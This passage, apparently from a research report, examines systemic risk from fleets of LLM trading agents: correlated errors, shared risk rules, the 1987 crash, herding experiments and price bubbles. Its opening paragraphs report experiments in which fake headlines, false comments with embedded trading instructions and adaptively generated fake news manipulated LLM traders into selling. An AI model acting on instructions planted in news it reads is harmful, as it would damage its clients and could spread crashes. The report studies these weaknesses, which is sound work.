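The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment does not show whether they did so because they believed the false statement or because they were following the instruction. A trading firm could design its agents to ignore instructions in the news, but they might still believe the news itself. The random traders could not read the comments, so their better results do not show that human investors would also have beaten the LLM traders. The experiment had only three runs of each setup. Every market contained a single model family, so it did not test a mixed fleet. The three-part split predicts that mixing families would help little here, because agents from every family would read the same false comments.

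Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that newer models from different developers reacted alike to false news. They gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google the same position, and all three sold all of it after one fake headline. The models also sold everything when shown the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000, a hoax that had fooled human investors too. Wang and Saxena then put 400 agents that behaved this way into a simulated market. The headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

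*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a program that wrote fake financial news and adjusted it based on a trading agent's responses. About 69 percent of the items got as far as the agent's decision, but only 26.7 percent changed what it traded. The effect on a fleet would depend on how correlated the agents' responses are. If agents respond independently, a typical item would change about a quarter of their trades, but if they all respond the same way, about one item in four would change every agent's trades and the rest would change none.

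### Opinions in the text

Shared information can make agents more alike even when it is true. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave a range of models 8,868 reports by stock analysts and asked whether the models were bullish, neutral or bearish on each company. The first sentence of each report contained the analyst's own rating. Hu and Zhao tested the original reports, a version without that sentence, and a version with a different, fake rating.

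| Model | Matched the analyst, rating removed | Matched the analyst, rating shown | Matched the fake rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% |

The first column is high partly because the rest of the report still supports the analyst's view and 72 percent of the ratings were bullish. The fake ratings are a better test of the rating's influence. Without any rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in about 13 percent of cases, so it could have matched a fake rating by chance at most that often. It matched in 34 percent, so the fake rating changed its answer in at least one case in five. Gemma 7B matched in 11 percent, which chance could explain. Susceptibility therefore varies a great deal between models, and Hu and Zhao found that it has little relation to model size.

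The models performed poorly even when they copied the analysts. With the ratings visible, nearly all the models were right about a third of the time, as the analysts were. This was worse than answering "neutral" every time, which would have scored 40 percent because 40 percent of the shares fell into that category. With the ratings removed, the models' accuracy varied more, from about 26 to 34 percent. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words raised most models' accuracy by a few points.

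Models given an analyst's opinion can still differ from one another. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast company earnings with and without analysts' forecasts as a starting point. When the models started from analysts' forecasts, their own forecasts moved closer to the analysts' and beat the best analyst about 7 percentage points less often. The models still differed in how far they adjusted the starting figure after reading a company's filing.

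The agents in these experiments never saw one another. Each followed an analyst's judgement, and many followed the same judgement, so the agreement among the agents was a response to a common signal, even though each may have set aside its own reading of the evidence.

### How much copies of one model differ

A fleet that runs on a single model can still have some variety. An LLM picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 in a small Llama model, and the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but the copies' mistakes were more varied because there were more of them, with accuracy down from about 70 percent to 62 percent.

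Begin and colleagues let between 5 and 40 copies bet on answers in a simulated prediction market, where the price represents the group's estimate. Adding copies did not help. The effective number of independent copies stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market was right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one copy alone. The copies could see the market price, but runs without a market produced a similar correlation, so they were not just following the price. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may make models fail together more than ordinary questions would.

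Training can make copies more alike. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer, tends to concentrate the model's responses on one type of answer. Begin and colleagues compared a larger open model, with 70 billion parameters, before and after this step. The share of wrong answers fell from 32 to 22 percent, but the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75.

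For right-or-wrong answers, s² is the share wrong multiplied by the share right, so it fell from about 0.22 to 0.17, while the floor, r s², rose from about 0.10 to 0.13. The better model was wrong less often on average, but its copies were more likely to all be wrong together. The owner of a single agent would prefer the better model, but an operator whose main worry is thousands of agents failing at once might reasonably prefer the weaker one.

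Using different instructions helped almost as much as using different models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies separate roles, such as a sceptic and a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) supports this, because much of the LLM error it measured depended on the combination of model and prompt. But the instructions have to differ substantially. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing "a" with "any" in requests such as "Name a computer scientist" barely changed the number of different valid names, from 33.2 to 32.7.

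Retraining the same starting model with a different random seed also adds little variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges made this way, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

Copies of a model can also disagree with each other and still make the same mistake on average. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated asset markets, each filled with copies of a single model, and split the copies' price forecasting errors into two parts. The shared error was the distance between their average forecast and the asset's true value, and the rest was the spread of individual forecasts around that average. Five models produced price bubbles, and in four of them the shared error was larger than the spread, although the spread was considerable. An operator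 could easily mistake the range of forecasts in such a market for independent judgement.

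## Shared risk rules that sell into a falling market

LLM agents that disagree about every stock can still sell on the same day if each follows a rule to hold fewer shares when the market falls. American pension funds used such a rule in 1987, and that October it required far more selling than the market could absorb.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The rule was known as portfolio insurance. A computer model calculated how to split a fund between shares and cash at each level of the market, with less in shares as the market fell. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains that the firms running these programs updated the calculation only from time to time and traded in batches, because constant adjustment was slow and expensive. They usually sold index futures instead of shares, because futures were cheaper to trade and many firms had no authority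 to sell their clients' shares.

In a simple version of the rule, a fund has $100 million and wants never to drop below $80 million. It keeps three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million. The fund should now hold $42 million of shares but still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million, or 22 percent of its shares. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, found that a typical real model called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall.

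The task force reported estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, an amount that had more than quadrupled during 1987. Pension funds that adopted it typically bought more shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after disappointing trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close it was down about 10 percent. With $60 billion under the rule, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one client, which had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, learned that it should sell 70 percent of its remaining shares on Monday.

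On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly, out of $21 billion traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The task force estimated that the formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode.

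Other traders made this worse. They understood the formulas and could see that the insurers were behind schedule, so they sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. A week earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that portfolio insurance might turn a decline into a rout. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Any one insurer could have sold its futures easily on an ordinary day, and each had planned as if it would be the only one selling.

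### How a first fall grows

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by d percent. Funds that follow the rule sell, and their sales lower prices by a further k × d, where k is the loop gain. That fall prompts sales that lower prices by k² × d, and so on. The total fall, T, is:

T = d + kd + k²d + k³d + …

Everything after the first d is k times the whole series, so T = d + kT, which gives the same multiplier as before:

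T = d ÷ (1 − k)

With a gain of 0.5, a first fall of 4 percent grows to a total of 8 percent. With a gain of 0.8, the successive falls are 4, 3.2, 2.56, about 2.05 percent and so on, and they add up to 20 percent.

The gain is the value of the shares under the rule, times the portion sold for each 1 percent fall, times the price fall that each $1 billion of sales causes. In the first row of the table, a 1 percent fall leads to $1 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 0.5 percent.

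| Case | Shares under the rule | Portion sold per 1% fall | Price fall per $1 billion sold | k | A 4% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 8% |
| More money | $80 billion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Stronger rule | $50 billion | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Thinner market | $50 billion | 2% | 0.8% | 0.8 | 20% |

A fund can easily make the rule stronger without noticing. Suppose the fund in the earlier example raises its minimum to $85 million and holds four times the difference in shares. It still starts with $60 million of shares, but after a 10 percent fall it sells $18 million instead of $12 million. A lender was involved in August 2007, but this rule calls for the sale whether or not the fund has borrowed.

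### How much of the 1987 crash the loop explains

Estimates of k for 1987 differ widely, mainly because economists disagree about how far a sale moves the price. According to *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023), portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days, or 0.63 percent of the value of the market. If selling 1 percent of a market lowers its price by at most 1 percent, as is commonly assumed, those sales would account for a fall of at most 0.63 percent, but the Dow fell about 32 percent. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, doubted that selling one share in every 500 could lower the market by 20 percent.

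Kyle and Obizhaeva think this reasoning wrongly treats the whole market like a single company's shares. In their theory, trading in the index runs about 225 times faster than trading in a less active share. Selling 5 percent of one day's index volume is therefore like selling 5 percent of a day's volume in such a share every day for 225 days. Their formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual shares, predicts that the insurers' sales would lower the market by 16.77 percent.

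Because T = d + kT, the gain k is the fraction of the total fall that the rule's own selling caused. The common assumption implies a k of about 0.02 (0.63 ÷ 32), which would mean that nearly all of the fall had other causes. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies a k of about 0.52, meaning that the rule's selling turned a fall of about 15 percent into one of 32 percent. Both figures include the effect of traders who sold ahead of the insurers in the first fall. The formulas prompted those sales too, so the true gain may have been higher.

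There are two reasons to be careful with the larger figure. First, the same formula predicts a fall of only 0.61 percent for the 2010 flash crash, when the actual fall was 5.12 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the selling explains the gap. Second, Kyle had been on the staff of the task force.

Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, give another reason why modest sales could have a large effect. In their model, investors use prices to judge what shares are worth. A fall caused by formula-driven selling can therefore look like bad news, and investors who might have bought hold back. *Crash showed danger of 'insured' assets* (1997) cites their result that insuring 5 percent of the market could set off a 30 percent fall if other investors were unaware of the insurers' plans. The article also describes a remedy proposed by Robert Ferguson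 and John O'Brien, in which insurers would sign contracts with willing buyers in advance, fixing the price of each sale and the market level that would trigger it.

Staff at the CFTC, the futures regulator, rejected the idea of a cascade. The agency's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) put sales by portfolio insurers and similar hedgers at 10 to 30 percent of daily volume in the main index futures contract. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* attributes 12 to 24 percent of the selling to portfolio insurance. The task force's figure of 40 percent is higher partly because it left out market makers.

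The CFTC staff also found that the insurers' heaviest selling on 19 October did not coincide with the steepest price falls, and that many firms sold less than their plans required. This is evidence against a simple loop in which falling prices triggered formula-driven sales that pushed prices down further. The evidence is weaker if traders sold before the insurers did, because prices would then have fallen before the insurers' sales. The lack of a rebound is harder to explain away. The Dow fell 508 points that day, and a week later it was only 55 points above that day's close. In August 2007, by contrast, the quantitative funds' portfolios recovered within days once the forced selling ended. The CFTC staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth, which is probably right for a good part of the fall.

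### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli (2026) asks whether AI advisers could repeat the 1987 crash with ordinary people's savings. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* simulates a market with 20 shares and a few thousand clients. Each client has an agent that reads the news, forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The agents follow equations that Kohli set to match measurements of real language models, but are not language models themselves.

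Part of each agent's view is common to all models, part comes from its provider and part is specific to its client. For the common part, Kohli uses the correlation of 0.48 from the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues. One provider serves 80.5 percent of the agents, matching the largest provider's share of chatbot use in September 2026. Agents also expect recent returns to continue. Each agent updates its view only when its client starts a conversation, which becomes more likely after a large market move.

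Each agent's risk check runs daily. Half of the agents have a volatility target and sell shares when recent price swings are too large. Three in ten have a loss limit, selling half their shares once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak and buying them back when the loss shrinks to 7.5 percent. Agents normally complete their trades the same day, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 sold more slowly than their formulas required, and some ignored the formulas.

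The price fall grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much causes only twice the fall, and the effect fades over the following weeks. Each extra sale in a large wave therefore moves the price less, which weakens the loop as it grows. The derivation above assumed instead that price falls are proportional to sales.

Kohli used the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 (8,312 days) to represent everything else that moves prices. The simulation reshuffles these returns in blocks of about 20 days, which keeps turbulent periods together. In the standard version, the agents manage 5 percent of the market and replace their portfolios about once a year.

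The simulation tracks what prices would have been without the agents, which isolates their effect. The main measure, tail selling, is how far the agents' trading lowers the index over five days, at the threshold of the worst 1 percent of cases. When the agents managed 5 percent of the market, tail selling was 141 basis points (1.41 percent), so they lowered the index by at least that much in about one five-day period out of a hundred. It was 62 basis points when they managed 1 percent of the market and 216 when they managed 15 percent. Annual volatility rose only from 19.5 percent without agents to 19.7 percent with the largest share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the risk.

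### Shared views and shared rules

To find the cause of the tail selling, Kohli compared the AI advisers with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views and risk rules but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI advisers produced 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail selling. The size of this difference is uncertain, since each figure came from only three runs and the ratio with 5 percent of the market was 1.82 ± 0.79.

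Making the agents' views more alike had no such effect. Tail selling was no higher with a single provider than with many. By the effective-number formula, the agents' views were equivalent to those of 2.0 independent investors, and perfect diversity of providers would have raised this only to 3.5. An agent that comes to favour one share usually sells another to pay for it. If a million agents make the same switch, one price jumps and another drops, but the index hardly moves. An agent following a risk rule, by contrast, sells every share at once and keeps the cash.

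When agents traded strongly on their views, tail selling was higher with independent views than with a single provider, at 205 basis points against 144. Kohli attributes this to the square-root rule. Shared views leave individual shares with large backlogs of buying or selling, and a market-wide sale then moves those shares' prices less. The pattern largely disappeared when price moves were proportional to sales, so it is weak evidence about real markets.

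Kohli concludes that shared views crowd investors into the same individual shares. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weaker than for the risk rules. When agents traded more strongly on their views, they raised the measure of extreme moves in single shares from 390 to 485 basis points, while tail selling in the index stayed about the same. But that test changed how strongly agents acted on their views, not how similar the views were. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the swings between shares by only 5 percent, give or take 3, and by about 1 percent when agents traded at normal strength. Making views more specific to each client reduced the swings by up to 15 percent.

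The number of providers mattered much more when one of them failed. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 105 basis points when that provider had 80 percent of the agents, 67 when it had 40 percent and 19 when it had 10 percent. When every provider received the same false news, the index fell by 122 to 128 basis points, whether the market had one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

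### Past crashes with AI advisers added

Kohli also replayed the actual returns from seven difficult periods, with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The third column of the table shows how much the agents changed the total fall from peak to trough. A negative number means a shallower fall.

| Period | Fall without agents | Change in the total fall (basis points) | Agents' largest effect along the way (basis points) |
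|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +253 | 561 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | +109 | 351 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +178 | 343 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | +88 | 312 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +858 | 939 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |

The agents deepened the rapid fall of early 2020 the most, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and had begun buying back before the market reached its lowest point, so they didn't make that low any deeper. A client who needed money in mid-2008 could still have lost from the early selling. The figures for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

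These replays hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. If a real crash had been 8.6 points deeper, other investors might have panicked, or bargain hunters might have bought sooner.

### Remedies that worked in the simulation

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients, views and returns as the standard version.

| Remedy | Change in tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
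| Views much more specific to each client | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's view | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| Cap on the agents' share of daily trading | −35% |
| Spread trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% |

Random noise also made the agents trade so much that clients lost more than 2 percentage points a year. The cap limited agents to 10 percent of a day's normal volume once their combined orders passed 20 percent. On its own, it took effect on 14.6 percent of days, but in the combined package it did so on only 0.7 percent, because the other two measures had already reduced the agents' combined orders. The package had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut tail selling by 59 to 70 percent in all 14 variations of the model that Kohli tried.

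The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings cut tail selling by 65 percent and slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut it by 34 percent and varied settings made no clear difference. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite. It covered only how agents react to their own effect on prices, but in the full model, agents with volatility targets reacted mostly to turbulence they had not caused. Slower trading cannot remove that turbulence, but agents with different targets react to it at different times.

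Spreading out a sale gives other traders a chance to sell first. Kohli acknowledges that the simulation has no traders who anticipate the agents' orders. After the first day of a five-day sale, an agent still has four-fifths left to sell, and anyone who knows the rule can work that out. The insurers were in the same position on the Friday before the 1987 crash, when other traders sold ahead of them. Traders who anticipate the orders could also help, because in Gennotte and Leland's model, investors who know that a sale is mechanical have less reason to take it for bad news.

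To enforce the cap, someone has to know the agents' combined orders across competing companies. Kohli proposes that each company submit only a total, with enough random noise added to conceal any one client's trades. With a million clients or more, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when nothing was wrong.

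### How strong the simulated loop was

Kohli's estimates show only a weak feedback loop, although the paper compares the AI advisers to the portfolio insurers of 1987. In one stressed variant, every agent had a risk rule and price falls were proportional to sales, which removes the dampening from the square-root rule. Tail selling rose from 308 to 1,052 basis points as the agents' share of the market went from 5 to 20 percent. Even then, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a first fall by about 6 percent. A gain of 0.52, which Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate implies for 1987, would more than double the first fall.

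A forecasting test on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings gave a similar result. Kohli built a fragility index from the variability of the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices, and divided it by 1 − k. In markets held back for checking, the index from the first two and a half years explained 56 percent of the variation in tail selling over the next two and a half years. The index explained the same share without the loop gain, and the concentration of providers explained none.

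Most of the selling in the model therefore seems to be a response to a common signal. Turbulent returns triggered many agents' rules at about the same time, and the price falls that followed triggered few further sales. This mechanism differs from the spiral that people fear from portfolio insurance, but it is still dangerous, as the 2020 replay shows. It also explains why varied settings work so well.

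The estimate of 0.06 may be too low for the worst days. Kohli multiplies the average effect of the agents' trades on prices by their average response to the previous day's return. The risk rules respond to volatility and accumulated losses, and on most days they trigger no trades, so an average over several years could hide a strong feedback loop in one bad week.

The results also depend on Kohli's assumptions about how many AI advisers would use each risk rule and how much of the market they would manage, because no data yet exist on how such advisers trade at scale. The simulation covers only large American companies, whose shares are among the easiest to sell.

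The market's stability depended on whether enough buyers remained. In one variation, Kohli let liquidity shrink in turbulent markets, so that a day's sales could have up to twice their usual effect on prices, and the market remained stable. When sales could have up to three times their usual effect, the agents' influence on prices grew without bound in one of three runs. All three runs stayed stable when the agents used varied settings, spread-out trades and the cap.

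## Agents that copy one another

The advisers in Kohli's simulation sold together without watching one another. Agents that can see each other's choices may also herd in the strict sense, like the diners in Banerjee's restaurant example.

### When a trader should ignore its own signal

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and anyone can buy or sell one unit at a fixed price of $50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees all the earlier trades and a private signal, which is either white (suggesting $100) or blue (suggesting $0). Each signal is right 70 percent of the time.

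The odds of $100 against $0 start at 1 to 1. A white signal multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and a blue signal multiplies them by 3/7.

The first trader sees white, values the asset at $70 and buys. The second trader can tell from this purchase that the first saw white. If she sees white too, the odds rise to 49 to 9 and she buys. If she sees blue, the two signals cancel and the asset is worth exactly its price. We assume she then follows her own signal and sells.

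Suppose the second trader also buys. The third trader knows of two white signals, so even if his own is blue, the odds are 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3. The asset is then worth $70 to him and costs $50, so he should buy whatever his signal is. The fourth trader therefore learns nothing from his purchase, and she should buy for the same reason. This is an information cascade, in which people's actions no longer depend on their private signals. It starts as soon as the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two.

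If each trader's signal is right 70 percent of the time, the first two signals are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time. Otherwise they cancel and the process starts again. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong action about 16 percent of the time, which is 9 ÷ (9 + 49). *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls a cascade that settles on the worse action a "pessimism trap". Each trader gains by copying, because a trader who relied on one signal would be wrong 30 percent of the time, but a hundred traders who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong.

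### How a moving price changes the answer

Prices in real markets move when people trade. In a 1998 model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, a market maker revises the price after every trade. If the market maker can interpret the trades as well as the traders can, the price always equals the value that past trades imply.

| Earlier trades | Value to a trader who sees white | Value to a trader who sees blue | Fully adjusted price |
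|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 |
| One purchase | $84.48 | $50.00 | $70.00 |
| Two purchases | $92.70 | $70.00 | $84.48 |

The price is always between the two values, so a trader who sees white should buy and one who sees blue should sell. Copying earlier buyers brings no profit, because the price already includes what they knew.

This no longer holds when the market maker is less sure than the traders that trades carry information. Suppose there is only a 15 percent chance that news has changed the asset's value. Without news, the asset is worth $50 and everyone trades at random. Traders who receive a signal know that there is news and that 95 percent of trades come from others with signals. The market maker doesn't know whether there is news, so it puts the chance that any given trade is informed at only 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14 percent.

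After two purchases, this cautious market maker raises the price only to about $58. A trader with a blue signal values the asset at about $69 and should buy anyway. The herd is temporary because the price keeps rising slowly as people buy. Once the price exceeds what a trader with a blue signal would pay, private signals matter again.

### Four language models in a herding experiment

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions of the market on 32 finance professionals in London and published the results in 2009. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated the experiment with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They first circulated their results in September 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all four LLMs.

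Before each trade, participants stated what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. Anyone who planned the same trade for both was ignoring the signal. The LLM figures below are averages across the four models.

| Planned action | Professionals, fully adjusted price | LLMs, fully adjusted price | Professionals, slow price | LLMs, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
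| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on both | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

With the slow price, copying the majority was the most profitable choice in about 37 percent of the LLMs' decisions, but they never did it. Hansen and Lee estimate that herding would have been profitable in nearly 40 percent of the professionals' decisions, and that the professionals herded profitably in about 4 percent.

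The LLMs mostly did not herd, because they ignored the trading history when they valued the asset. In one session, the price was about 62 in the experiment's fictional currency after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a blue signal meant a 30 percent chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and planned to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset's expected value was 83 even after a blue signal, so selling would have lost about 21 on average.

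The same mistake explains much of the difference between the two markets. An agent that always values the asset at 70 or 30 follows its signal as long as the price is between those numbers. The slow price rarely left that range, so the agents looked almost perfectly rational. The fully adjusted price reaches 70 after a single purchase, and the agent then sees no profit in buying on a white signal. After a second purchase the price reaches 84, and the agent sells regardless of its signal. Whenever the LLMs ignored their signals and traded in that market, they traded against the crowd.

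Llama 3 fits this account less well. It followed its signals in 98 percent of decisions when the price was fully adjusted, and its written explanations mentioned earlier trades more often than the other models' did. The explanations were consistent with the trades, but Hansen and Lee acknowledge that such explanations may not show how a model reached its decision.

Hansen and Lee also tried a fixed price, as in the first example above. The agents followed their own signals more than 99 percent of the time, although copying would have been better in 38 percent of decisions. Giving them the role of a professional trader, or promising them a million pounds per unit of profit, led to no meaningful herding.

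Hansen and Lee did get the agents to herd by telling them outright when it was the best choice. In the slow-price market, these agents herded profitably in 47 percent of decisions, while herding would have been profitable in 82 percent. Their average expected profit was about four times that of the uninstructed agents. A trading firm could not give this instruction, because nobody in a real market knows when copying is optimal. But the calculation the agents missed takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and current models solve far harder problems, so they may well notice what earlier trades reveal and herd when it is profitable.

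More profitable herding would not necessarily make prices more accurate. In a simulation of 100 trading periods based on these results, the median pricing error shrank fastest with the instructed agents, but the average error did not shrink to zero because a few cascades started from wrong signals and left the price almost 100 away from the true value.

### Low herding and high correlation

Hansen and Lee suggest that agents that rely on private information might make markets more varied and less prone to bubbles. That depends on the agents having different information. In the experiment, a computer drew a separate signal for each trade.

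Suppose 1,000 agents always follow their signals, and each signal is right 70 percent of the time. If each agent has its own independent signal, about 700 will trade in the right direction, and the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all read the same signal, there is a 30 percent chance that all 1,000 will trade in the wrong direction. No agent copies another in either case, so a test for herding would give both groups the same perfect score.

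The second case is probably closer to how LLM agents will trade. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a set of conference comments on the study, Liu points out that almost all the information available to AI is public and asks what would count as a private signal. Hansen and Lee themselves note that investors' signals could become more alike if they use AI to interpret the news.

Another of their tests shows how a shared bias can lead agents to the same mistake. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the LLMs followed their signals in 99 percent of decisions. With the colours reversed, this dropped to 51 percent. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, and Llama 3 often bought on both colours, partly because it still treated green as encouraging. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Every agent in a fleet running on Claude 3.5 would have made the same mistake at once, without seeing any other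 agent.

Agents that try to avoid a crowd can still form one if they reason in similar ways. In a minority game, players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a pilot with 11 LLM agents per game. The choices of the more capable "frontier" agents had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 with one another, while those of the other agents were almost uncorrelated. The variance of the split between the two options, relative to the number of players, rose from 0.89 with one frontier agent to 1.60 with six.

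### Agents that follow a popularity count

LLMs copy far more readily when their own information is vague. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. Each LLM agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of agents had no information about the others. In eight separate groups, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in another eight, the most recommended songs were also listed first.

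When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents had chosen independently. The average shift, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was about nine times as large as among the human participants when the list was in random order, and four times as large when it was sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted groups predicted a song's later success better than its independent popularity did.

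Human groups partly corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' independent popularity better than the first half did. The LLM groups with sorted lists did not improve on average.

The comparison with humans is loose, because people listened to real recordings and chose how many songs to try. The agents also had no reward for being right and could learn little about a song from its title alone, so it was reasonable for them to use the count as a guide. This may be why the results differ so much from those of Hansen and Lee, whose agents could rely on an easy calculation because their signal had a stated accuracy of 70 percent.

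More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people did. But in the earlier tests of correlated errors, more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, so better models may still fail together even if they copy each other less.

An operator can predict such cascades without running a whole fleet, according to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026). In that study, agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of a single agent were enough to predict how far a post would spread, provided the tests varied both the number of accounts the agent followed and the fraction that had shared the post. Both matter because an agent may respond differently to two sharers out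 of four than to ten out of twenty.

### Price bubbles in markets of LLM traders

In a bubble, people may buy an asset they consider overpriced because they expect others to pay more. Economists have produced bubbles in the laboratory since the 1980s, using assets whose true value the participants can calculate.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments with six older models. Each market contained 20 copies of one model. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5 percent interest, so the asset was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14. Traders also received 14 for it at the end.

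Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about 1 of the true value on average. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5 produced a steady rise without a crash. Both typically had errors of 4 to 5. The average price in the human markets was typically off by about 21. The LLM traders' strategies also varied less than the humans', so the LLMs stayed near the true value partly because they traded alike. When the researchers mixed the six models, two markets stayed near 14 and one formed a bubble.

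Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put 14 of them into a close variant of the same market. The agents expected recent price rises to continue and traded on those expectations more consistently than human investors do. During bubbles, they wrote plans to chase rising prices and ride the bubble. The bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged these habits and larger when prompts encouraged them, which is good evidence that the habits helped cause the bubbles.

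*Machine Spirits*, in which five of 15 models produced bubbles, used a market where six agents forecast the price and their forecasts determined it:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts the latest price, any gap from 60 shrinks by about 5 percent each round. The agents have to forecast two rounds beyond the latest price they know. But if they all expect the last rise to repeat in both rounds, a price that has gone from 60 to 61 continues to 62.9 and then 66.3.

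*Machine Spirits* also tested markets that mixed different models. In identical setups, the price sometimes settled at the asset's true value and sometimes went through repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents came from models that formed bubbles by themselves. Advanced models that had forecast the true value among their own copies began to follow trends when the other agents did. This made sense because the experiment paid them for predicting the price, whatever the asset was worth. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the others would forecast, which raised its profits and made the price swing more.

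These agents saw only past prices, not each other's forecasts. Their bubbles came from feedback through a shared state, the price, though an agent that sets aside its own valuation because others are buying is also close to herding. The experiments' results conflict too much to show whether LLM traders would make real markets calmer. They do show that testing a model only with copies of itself is a poor way to predict how it will behave among different agents.

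### Runs, where leaving early pays

Other people's actions matter in an information cascade because they reveal information, whereas in a bank run they matter because each withdrawal leaves less money for everyone else.

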